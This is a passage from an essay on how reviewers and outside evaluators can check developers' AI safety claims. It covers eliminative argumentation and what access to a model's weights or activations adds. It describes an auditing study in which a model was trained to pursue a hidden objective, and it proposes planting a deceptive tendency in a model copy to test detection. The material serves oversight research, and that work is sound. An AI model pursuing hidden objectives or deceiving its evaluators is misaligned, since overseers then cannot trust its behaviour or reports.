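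Bloomfield and colleagues intend the method partly as a defence against confirmation bias. A stronger version, eliminative argumentation, reverses the whole safety case by having engineers list the reasons the main claim could be false and try to rule out each one. Engineers at BlackBerry QNX used this kind of argument when they set out to show that their product was unsafe.

Hobbs's account of that exercise, at a single company, is still the main evidence for the approach. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method but do not test whether reviewers who use it find more flaws. In principle, the method should affect good and bad claims differently, because a sound claim can regain credibility once someone has answered the doubts about it, but nobody has measured whether this happens.

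The method also depends on somebody thinking of the right doubts, such as the lack of a null-model check, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave the search for them to a separate document. A developer could also appear thorough by answering a long list of easy doubts. Auditors could guard against this by writing their own list before they read the developer's.

### What access to the model adds

Reviewers usually need an experiment to settle a doubt about a model's internals. A reviewer who has only a report can ask the developer to run one, but has to trust the developer's choice of cases and account of the results. An evaluator with access to the model can choose the cases and see the results directly.

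| Developer's claim | What a reader of the report can check | What an evaluator with access can also check |
|---|---|---|
| This feature represents violence | Whether the passages in the report fit the label | How the feature responds to passages the evaluator chooses |
| The feature caused the refusal | Whether the report includes an intervention and a control | Whether suppressing the feature has more effect than suppressing random ones |
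| The model has no tendency to deceive | Whether the report describes the search and its limits | Whether the same search finds a tendency that researchers planted in a copy of the model |

Evaluators need different access for each row. They can test a model's behaviour if they can send it prompts, but they need access to its activations to read a feature and permission to train a copy of the model to plant a tendency.

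The best evidence that such access matters comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, March 2025). Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and didn't find it. With so few teams, the result is only suggestive, and it doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped. The teams were also looking for a fault themselves, not judging someone else's explanation.

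Some outside evaluators may soon have closer access. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should have embedded third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Both commitments are voluntary. How much they help reviewers will depend on whether the evaluators can run their own experiments on the models' internals and publish results that the company dislikes.

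An embedded evaluator would also work alongside the people whose findings are under review, and could come to trust a finding because of those people, as some of the philosophy students did with the logit lens. Policymakers would still receive a written report, but its author would have less reason than the developer to make the model look safe.
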